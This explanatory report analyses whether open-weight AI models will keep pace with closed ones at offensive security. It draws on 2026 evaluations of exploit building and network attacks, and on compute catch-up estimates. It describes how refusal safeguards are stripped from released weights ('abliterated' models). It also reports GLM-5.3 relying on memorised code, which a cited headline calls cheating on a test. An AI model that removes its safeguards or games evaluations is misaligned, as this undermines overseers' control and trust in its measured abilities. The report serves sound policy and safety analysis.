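# Will open-source offensive tools stay advanced and widely used as AI models improve?

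## What is the disagreement about?

Offensive security tools are programs that find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Many are free to download, and criminals, professional testers and hobbyists often use the same ones. Some AI models can now serve as offensive tools too, because they can find a flaw in software and write working attack code with little human help. People disagree about whether openly available models will stay nearly as good at attack as the best commercial ones, and about whether people will keep using such tools once defences improve.

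The question of whether offensive tools will stay widely used is much older than AI. Software publishers have spent decades fighting tools that strip copy protection, and phone and console makers have fought tools that unlock their devices. AI models have been able to attack computers for only a few years, so any answer relies heavily on the older cases.

### The terms

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as the values that training adjusts and that represent what the model knows. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Leading examples include the Chinese companies' models from DeepSeek, Z.ai (the GLM series) and Moonshot (the Kimi series), and OpenAI, Meta and Google have also released some. The developer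 of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private and controls the interface through which people use it.

Many people call open-weight models "open source". *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses the term more strictly, to mean the weights plus the training data and code, and few of the strongest models come with all three. The distinction matters much less to an attacker than to a researcher who wants to reproduce a model, because the attacker needs only the weights and a way to run them.

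A downloaded model by itself only produces text. To attack anything, it needs computing power and a harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, which Nathan Lambert wrote in April 2026 after Anthropic announced a closed model with strong hacking skills, treats weights, harness and computing power as three separate hurdles. Lambert guessed that a model of 8 trillion parameters would need something like a hundred high-end Nvidia chips, at about $10,000 a day. He warned readers not to take his figures as ground truth, and the largest open-weight models at the time were nearer 1 trillion parameters. Still, more people can download a very large model than can run it.

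An attacker usually wants an exploit, which is code or input that uses a software flaw to make a system do what it should not. An offensive tool is any software used to find or exploit weaknesses, including an AI model with its harness. A circumvention tool is software that removes or avoids a restriction on a product, such as copy protection, a device lock or a model's refusal of certain requests. The two categories overlap, since unlocking a phone often takes an exploit. But the person who unlocks a phone often owns it, while an offensive tool is normally used against someone else, and this difference matters when counting harm.

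Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of an AI model. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, and banning accounts.

### Why nobody can take a released model back

Most of these safeguards work only because users reach the model through its developer. Every request to a closed model passes through the company's servers, where the company can read or block it. The company can also ban the account that sent it, and change the model if somebody finds a way around the rules. An open-weight model runs on the user's own machine or a rented one, so its developer doesn't see the requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that after release the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, control access or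 withdraw the model, because copies can circulate and run on private systems.

Open-weight models are released with their refusal training, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model, or alter the weights directly, until it stops refusing. Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless", which is a little too strong. In its survey of ways to manage open-weight models, AISI agrees that users can trivially disable safeguards shipped alongside a model, but finds them useful against accidents and against unsophisticated users, who may not know how to disable them or may not bother.

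A developer has the most control over a model before releasing it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Once the weights were released, Z.ai had no comparable option.

Both sides agree that developers cannot take back a model's weights after release, but they disagree about what follows from this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that it is one reason why open models may carry more risk. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies that favour such models, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

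### Two claims that people run together

The capability claim is that open models will stay about as advanced as closed ones. The use claim is that circumvention falls as defences improve. People who expect open tools to last will tend to accept the first claim and reject the second. How good a tool is does not determine whether people will use it, though the two are easy to conflate.

Whether open-source offensive tools stay advanced and whether they stay widely used are separate questions, and the answer to one does not settle the other. The first depends on how far these tools are from the best ones available. The second depends on the tool, the target, and whether the person using it thinks the attempt is worth the trouble. A tool far behind the best can still break into a poorly defended system.

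| | People keep using the tools | Use falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Open models keep pace** | Attackers run tools close to the best available, without safeguards, against targets that still repay the effort | The tools are nearly as good as any, but targets have become too hard, or a cheap lawful alternative has removed the motive |
| **Open models fall behind** | The tools are out of date and still work on systems that nobody has updated | The tools stop working on most targets, and users give up |

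*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the London defence and security institute RUSI, reports that most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models, even though open ones offer near-frontier capabilities. This suggests that capability and a lack of safeguards don't alone determine which models criminals use. The evidence is skewed, however, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their own services and publish what they catch, whereas nobody can publish a similar report on models that run on private machines. Some of the difference may therefore reflect what gets documented.

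Testing the capability claim also requires a unit. The usual one is the lag between the first closed model to reach a score and the first open-weight model to match it. AISI put this lag at four to seven months on security tasks in mid-2026, and Barry gives a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A steady lag does not mean a steady difference in ability, since models improve more in six months when progress is fast. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" but cautions that a single number hides which capabilities they cover. An open model could be close to closed models at writing code and far behind at running a long attack without help.

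### What would it mean for use to fall?

The use claim is vaguer still. "Use falls" can mean that fewer people try, that fewer attempts succeed, or that less harm results. These are different quantities, and a simple product shows how they relate:

harm = people × attempts per person × share of attempts that succeed × average harm per success

The number of attackers and their success rate can both fall while the number of break-ins rises, so neither measure alone shows whether defenders are better off. In an invented example, a thousand people make ten attempts each and 2% of the attempts succeed, which gives 200 break-ins. Defences then improve, half the people give up, and the success rate drops to 1%. But those who remain use an automated tool to make a hundred attempts each, and 500 of their 50,000 attempts succeed.

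The average harm per successful attack can also change on its own. Casual attackers are likely to give up first, so those who remain may be more skilled and pick richer targets. Average harm can also fall, since a company that keeps good backups and separates its networks may suffer more intrusions than before but lose less from each. An exploit is also only part of an attack. Lambert (2026) makes this point in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* about a flaw in the Firefox browser, where the attacker still has to set up a malicious website and get a victim to visit it.

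People disagree about what counts as harm from circumvention tools. A publisher may count a copied game as a lost sale even if the person who copied it would never have paid. A phone owner who unlocks her own device may harm no one. In such cases, the tools could be very widely used and cause little harm.

Displacement also makes use hard to measure, because people blocked from one tool or route may switch to another. If a company bans a thousand accounts for misuse and half of their owners download an open-weight model instead, the company's service has a thousand fewer misused accounts, but overall misuse falls by at most half that amount. A decline in any one measure is therefore weak evidence for the use claim until someone has checked whether users switched to something else.

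### Arms-race reasoning and its limits

A common argument is that attackers and defenders are in an arms race. Successful attacks give defenders a reason to improve their defences, and attackers who still want what is protected then have a reason to improve their tools. On this view, both will keep improving and neither will get rid of the other.

The first part of the conclusion is reasonable, but the rest does not follow. The argument gives grounds to expect that attack and defence will both improve, but not that one will improve more than the other, and whether an attack works depends on the difference between them. For example, if both start at a level of 10, the argument is consistent with attack reaching 20 and defence 30 after some years, which would leave attackers worse off than when they started. It is equally consistent with attack reaching 30 and defence 20, which would leave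 defenders worse off.

It also assumes that attackers will keep attacking. They have a reason to do so only while an attempt is worth more than it costs. If a successful attack earns $1,000 and 2% of attempts succeed, an attempt is worth $20 on average, so an attacker who spends $5 per attempt will continue. A defence that cuts the success rate to 0.4% lowers that value to $4, and an attacker motivated by money will stop, even though the attack is still possible. If a new AI model then lowers the cost of an attempt to $1, the attack becomes profitable again.

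The outcome depends on three conditions, one of which is how hard attack is relative to defence. Attackers have long had an advantage because they need to find only one way in, while defenders have to cover them all. Amodei worries that biology is an especially bad case, because a capable model might help someone turn common materials into a weapon quickly, while a defence takes years to develop and deliver. Defenders are better placed in software, because they can run the same model on their own code and fix what it finds before anyone else looks.

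Another condition is whether the defender can update the product after release. The company behind an online service can close a hole for all its users in an afternoon. The maker of a device with a flaw built into its chip may have to wait for the next model to fix it. Most ordinary software falls between these cases, because a fix exists but takes time to reach people's machines.

The remaining condition is whether one success can be copied to everyone. Each break-in may take fresh work, but if one skilled person can package the result, everyone else's skill stops mattering. Defences can also spread by copying. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls that overstated, and it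 does depend on whether other potential victims install the system.

The three conditions give different answers for two contests involving open-weight models. The first is over the model's own refusals, and all three conditions count against the developer: removing refusals takes little effort, no update can reach the copies already released, and one person can remove the refusals and share the result. CBS News reported that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search for "abliterated", the usual word for a model whose refusals someone has removed. The second contest is between the model and the computers it might attack. The owners of those computers can still update them, so the model's attacks may fail even if its developer has lost control of it.

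### The main positions

One view is that open tools keep pace and stay in use. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* attributes much of this view to the Five Eyes cyber agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). It describes them as believing that nobody can restrict AI's offensive power to benign users any longer. On this view, organisations should prepare for attackers who have that power.

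The opposite view is that open tools will fall behind and lose users. Lambert makes a claim similar to the first part in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), where he expects the American closed labs to draw clearly ahead, though he admits surprise that they had not already done so. He does not say that use of open models will decline, and he expects businesses to adopt them more widely for repetitive work, so the claim that open tools will lose users needs a separate argument.

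A third group thinks open tools will trail closed ones but still be good enough to do harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* expects the best closed models to stay about six months ahead and criminals to use open models for hacking anyway. It expects billions of dollars in damage but no collapse, because governments would step in first. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) likewise judge in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that an open model released months after a closed one significantly adds to what malicious actors can do, though they acknowledge it can also help defenders.

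Others hold that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers. The signatories of the July letter argue that defenders need models comparable to those their attackers have, and Andrew Ng writes in his newsletter, The Batch, that open models make cyber defence easier. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The view that wide access helps defenders is compatible with any cell of the table, because it concerns who gains more from the tools. Someone who holds it may be glad to see open models keep pace and stay in wide use.

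## How far do open models trail closed ones at offensive security tasks?

On most tests from 2026, open-weight models trail the best closed ones at offensive security by four to eight months. The difference in ability also varies a lot, partly because of the models and partly because of how people test them. Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model of July 2026, built no complete exploit on a test where the leading closed models succeeded about half the time. A month later, another open model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model whose release Anthropic limited in April because of its hacking skills.

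### Months behind and points behind

Take any score s on a test. The time lag at that score is

lag(s) = date when the first open-weight model reached s − date when the first closed model reached s

and the score gap on day t is

gap(t) = best closed score on day t − best open-weight score on day t

Unlike the lag, the gap includes the progress closed models have made since they first reached s. If closed models improved at a constant rate, the two measures would provide the same information, because the gap would equal the lag multiplied by that rate.

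Models don't improve at a steady pace, so a lag in months doesn't convert reliably into a lag in points. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January the best open models had trailed by four months on average, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks to measure general ability, not security skills specifically. On this index, OpenAI's models rose from 141.6 (o3-mini, January 2025) to 159.4 (GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026), or 14 to 15 points a year. At that pace, models would gain only about 5 points in four months and would need more than six months to gain 8.

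Both averages can still be right. Suppose an open model scores 150 in April, and the first closed model to pass 150 scored 153 when it came out the previous December. The lag is four months, but the December model was already 3 points above the open model's score. If closed models gained another 5 points by April at their ordinary rate of progress, the gap is 8 points.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, with 153.5. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened Kimi K2.6's gap to the top closed model from about 6 points to nearly 8 but left the time lag at five months.

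A small error in one score can also make the lag jump. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 149.9, the lag would have been measured from GPT-5, a closed model from August 2025, and would have been more than eight months. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so an error of that size is quite possible.

### Short tasks and combined scores

AISI's July 2026 comparison used 70 self-contained problems, such as working out what a program does without its source code, or breaking weak encryption. Each model had five attempts at each problem, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. Eighteen problems suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and only eight need someone with at least ten years in the field.

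GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months in similar tests by AISI.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put GLM-5.2 in the same place by a different method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) borrows a technique from school testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

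p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model facing a task exactly at its own level succeeds half the time. Because the method takes difficulty into account, it can compare models that sat partly different tests. On the resulting scale GLM-5.2 came out level with Opus 4.6, four months its senior.

The four-month lag understates the gap between these models in July. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, while Mythos Preview scored 57%. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out in April, two months before GLM-5.2, but they did not affect the lag because no open model had reached their level. CAISI summarized GLM-5.2 as still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

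A study by the research group Lyptus measured models by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when a model succeeds at it half the time. The study used seven existing sets of security tasks and 291 new tasks, and 4o4-ai reports that ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates. According to agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 had horizons of just over three hours, and the open model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models.

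The study also found that the frontier horizon has doubled every 5.7 months among models since 2024. The lag is also 5.7 months, so an open model on that trend could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model. If the doubling time fell to four months and the lag stayed the same, the open model's horizon would drop to a little over a third of the closed model's.

Epoch AI later applied its index method to security alone, using about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about constructing exploits. GLM-5.3 scored highest among open models on this cyber index, matching where closed models were six to seven months earlier, according to the October 2026 entry in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings.

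### Building a working exploit

Finding a flaw is only the start of an attack. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) write that they were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and combine those into a complete attack.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well models can exploit 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for milestones, from crashing the program to controlling its memory. The top milestone is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target.

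In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Partial credit can make a weak model look stronger than it is, though, and Kimi K3 didn't reach arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The leading American models reached it on 20 of 41 on average, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives their average score as 76%. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on.

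Three weeks after that assessment came out, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that it produced a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), against 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Counting from April to August, the open model was about four months behind.

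Anthropic also used an internal test in which the model has to take control of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Tom's Hardware) reports success rates of 6% for Mythos Preview and 0% for both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had also failed on every task. The test can separate models that sometimes succeed from those that never do, but there were too few successes to rank GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview.

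The researchers then worked alongside the model on software with no prepared answers. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and chained them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing.

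Anthropic sells closed models and is campaigning for tighter rules, so it has a reason to present an open rival as dangerous, but less reason to advertise that a free model almost equals one of its own. CAISI, which doesn't sell models, published a separate assessment on 17 September and also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

However, Mythos Preview was no longer the best closed model by then. The leading models in the Kimi K3 assessment reached full code execution on about half of their samples, while Mythos Preview did so in 14% of Anthropic's attempts. The two groups ran the test differently, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but such a large difference suggests that the best closed models were much better than Mythos Preview by the summer. Z.ai's own results, which Axios reported in August, also placed GLM-5.3 behind Anthropic's Fable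 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench.

### Attacking a whole network

Open models fall further behind closed ones when an attack has many steps. AISI tests this with simulated company networks. The best known, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 on the short problems, but on this test it kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. It got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier that wasn't at the frontier even then.

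AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leans towards the general explanation that open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones.

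Kimi K3 again did better than GLM-5.2. It reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. AISI first saw a model complete the attack in April, when Mythos Preview finished three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. An open model therefore matched the first completion three months later, but open models' average progress was still below Mythos Preview's. In July, the best closed models were finishing six or seven attempts in ten.

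These networks are easier to attack than real ones because nobody is defending them, setting off an alert has no consequences, and the designers made sure a way through exists. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, once given access to the network.

The security company Irregular tests AI models on 13 scenarios based on real incidents. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so GLM-5.3 was about eight months behind by release dates.

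Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, built two simulated networks for a test whose results appeared in November 2026. In one, the model could get in through a public website, and in the other, it had to break into one company to reach a second company's systems. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol available only to approved partners completed an average of about 81% of the objectives, compared with 73% for an open-weight DeepSeek model.

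The gap between the two models was wider on the harder network than on average. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives there (87%) and DeepSeek met 21 (68%). If both networks count equally in the averages, DeepSeek must have scored slightly higher on the easier one, at roughly 78% to 75%. The closed model's entire advantage would then come from the harder network, where the attack crossed from one company to another.

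In another November test, an open model scored highest. The Israeli firm A Security planted 14 flaws in each of a set of newly built web applications and gave every model the same 100 leads to follow up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and the best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, each found 86% per run. DeepSeek's lead was a single flaw, 13 of 14 against 12. The test included no Anthropic models.

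### The estimates side by side

An asterisk marks a figure calculated for this report from release dates or doubling times, and a dash means the test gives no figure of that kind.

| Test | Open-weight model | Time lag | Open against closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Best since January 2026 | 4 months | 8 index points lower |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | Level with Opus 4.6 |
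| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | Level with Opus 4.5 |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | Level with Opus 4.5 |
| CAISI, combined cyber score | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | 21% against 57% on ExploitBench |
| Lyptus, time horizon | GLM-5 | 5.7 months | About half the task length* |
| UK AISI and CAISI, ExploitBench | Kimi K3 | – | 32% against 76% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, "The Last Ones" | Kimi K3 | – | 17 steps against 28.5 |
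| Fasano and colleagues, full exploits | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months* | 12% against 14% for Mythos Preview |
| Irregular, attack scenarios | GLM-5.3 | About 8 months* | – |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | – |
| Vals, two networks | DeepSeek | – | 73% against 81% |
| A Security, web applications | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | 93% against 86% |

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap depends heavily on whether the models could have seen the answers, as well as on task length. Across 17 general benchmarks, open models trail by roughly 4 to 6 months when the questions are public and by 8 to 10 months when testers keep them private. These benchmarks don't cover hacking, so the figures don't carry over directly. But the difference probably arises because public questions get into training data and developers can tune models to tests they can see, which applies to hacking benchmarks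 too. Some of the difference may also come from how the models are run. Testers with private questions often run open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the score.

Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had inserted into open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, Irregular found direct signs that the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. In some of these runs the model got an early clue from this memory, and in others the memory only supported a finding the model had already made. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so it isn't clear that memory favours open ones. A Security's result also counts against the idea that open models do well only on familiar material, because no model could have trained on its applications.

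Developers can also train models specifically for security. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. The company says, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from later training. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That lead is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is better overall, because Epoch AI had judged CyberGym nearly saturated by June, and strong models get similar scores once they can solve most of a test.

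An open model's lag in general ability is a poor guide to its lag at hacking. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was six months behind closed models in general ability but four months behind at security tasks. Kimi K3 was relatively weaker at security, scoring well on general tests but poorly on exploits.

Results also depend on the harness and on how much work a tester lets a model do. When the Lyptus researchers reran the tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed with a limit of 10 million tokens, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That increase is larger than the gap between GLM-5 and the frontier. A tester who sets a low limit may be measuring how efficiently a model uses tokens as much as what it can do.

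A good harness can also narrow the gap by doing some of the model's work. A Security's system splits the job among four agents and supplies the leads, so the model never has to plan a whole attack, which is where open models tend to stall. AISI made no special effort to tune its setup for open models and thinks it slightly underestimates them. An attacker who spends weeks adapting a harness to one model could get more out of that model than any of these testers did.

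Price matters because most tests compare models per attempt, while an attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts with a cheaper model. A full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. In the Vals test, an attempt cost $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek, so an OpenAI attempt at the top of that range cost as much as at least 15 DeepSeek attempts.

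Kimi K3 completed an attack in one attempt out of ten. If that rate holds and attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10), about what the best closed models achieve in a single attempt. But repetition only helps a model that sometimes succeeds. Kimi K3 built no full exploit for any of 41 flaws, and ten times as many attempts might still have produced none. A real company might also notice the failed attempts before one succeeds.

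Open models aren't always cheaper than closed ones. In A Security's test, the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85 per confirmed flaw. The open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81, but GLM-5.3, also open, cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model. These figures exclude some of the system's running costs.

Finally, comparisons can only include closed models that testers can use, and developers keep some of their best models for selected partners or don't release them at all. Epoch's table, for example, lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no score. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* reports Epoch's caveat that the true lag may be longer for this reason.

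Restricted models should count when estimating how much warning defenders get, because some defenders have them. But what a criminal gains by downloading an open model should be measured against the closed models that criminals can access, with safeguards in place. An open model that is six months behind a restricted model could be level with those.

### Is the distance changing?

AISI's figures suggest that open models are catching up at security tasks, with the lag falling from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Measures of general capability don't show the same narrowing. Epoch's estimate of the lag rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Across the 17 general benchmarks, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. CAISI also sees American models pulling away from Chinese ones, although The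 Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an index from Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap.

The estimated lag varies about as much with the method of measurement as it does over time. V4-Pro was five months behind closed models on AISI's short tasks, more than seven on AISI's simulated network, and about eight in CAISI's assessment across all subjects. The range for this one model covers most of the change in the lag that AISI reports between 2025 and 2026.

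Release timing adds more noise to the measured gap. GLM-5.2 was just over four months behind Opus 4.6 when it came out on 16 June, and more than five months behind by 15 July, the day before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, although GLM-5.2 itself had not changed. Only a handful of models have been the best open model at security tasks since 2025, and the improvements from one to the next have been uneven. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's earlier V3.1 at cyber tasks, while GLM-5.3 built exploits that no earlier open model had built in Anthropic's tests.

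AISI warned in July that its narrower range of four to seven months did not show whether open models could repeat the jump that closed ones had made in April. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploit building, with a confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GLM-5.3 is the first open model with a good claim to have made the same jump. Its lag was about four months by Anthropic's ExploitBench count and six to seven months on Epoch's broader index. Both figures fall inside AISI's range, so the lag so far looks more like it is fluctuating around half a year than steadily growing or shrinking.

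## What keeps open models close to the frontier, and could it stop?

Open models lag the frontier by around half a year, which is short considering how little money their developers have. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai, two leading Chinese developers, combined. Smaller developers keep up because the cost of training a model to a given standard falls quickly, and because they can learn from the leaders' methods and models. Those advantages could weaken, and some developers could stop releasing weights.

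### Falling costs help the leaders too

The cost of training a program to label the photographs in a standard test with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) attribute falls like this to chips that do more calculations per dollar and algorithms that need fewer calculations for the same result.

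"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" distinguishes two effects of greater compute efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the richest developers can build better models than before.

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a model, and a follower can spend $100 million. If costs then fall to a tenth, the follower can build the leader's old model, but the leader's next $1 billion buys a model that would previously have cost $10 billion. The follower may therefore be no closer to the leader than before.

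Leaders also raise their budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Followers narrow the gap when a task has a ceiling. For example, once programs could read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy, spending more improved them almost not at all. Strong models already have similar scores near the top of CyberGym, but their scores on ExploitBench still differ. Followers should therefore catch up at finding known flaws sooner than at building exploits.

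Only one follower has to catch up and release its weights for everyone to have the capability. The basic version of the argument leaves this out because it assumes that everyone has to train their own model.

### A simple catch-up calculation

Let s be the follower's budget as a fraction of what the leader spent, and let the cost of matching a given model fall by a factor of e each year (here e is not the mathematical constant). After t years the cost is 1/e^t of the original. The follower can afford it when e^t = 1/s, so

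t = ln(1/s) / ln(e)

With a tenth of the budget and a sixfold annual fall, t is 2.30/1.79, or 1.29 years, which is about 15 months.

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared Llama models of different sizes to learn how much extra computing raises ability, then attributed the rest of the improvement among leading models to better methods. The range runs from 1, at which the follower never catches up, to 50, at which it needs seven months. The central estimate rises to ninefold when the analysis uses the most efficient models instead of the most capable.

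*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The paper records the least computing anyone had used to reach each of a series of ability levels, and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average was 60-fold a year and the median was 16-fold. The author expected 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. An earlier study, which covered only pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), had found about threefold a year.

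| Annual fall in cost | Basis | Wait with a tenth of the budget | Wait with a third of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 25 months | 12 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 15 months | 7 months |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 13 months | 6 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 10 months | – |
| 20-fold | MIRI, author's expectation | 9 months | – |
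| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | – |

The last column shows what happens if followers can match the effect of a much larger budget by training on the leaders' outputs. It is blank for MIRI because MIRI's estimate already includes models trained this way, whereas Ho and colleagues excluded them.

MIRI's figure is closer to what the formula needs, but it rests on few models. The results for individual ability levels range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that newer models are more closely tuned to benchmarks. Reasoning models also shift some of the computation from training to use, which an estimate based on training alone misses. The critic still predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year for one ability level. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of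 AI progress* that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change such estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

Observed lags of four to seven months are shorter than most of those in the table. A developer with a tenth of the budget would need costs to fall 52-fold a year to stay seven months behind, and 1,000-fold a year to stay four months behind. The second figure is hard to believe, so the formula must omit something.

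DeepSeek's R1 gives a rough check on MIRI's range. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computing used for OpenAI's o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that an updated R1 matched the first version of o1 on a set of reasoning tests after 8.5 months. Together, these figures imply that the computing needed fell 26-fold a year, well within MIRI's range.

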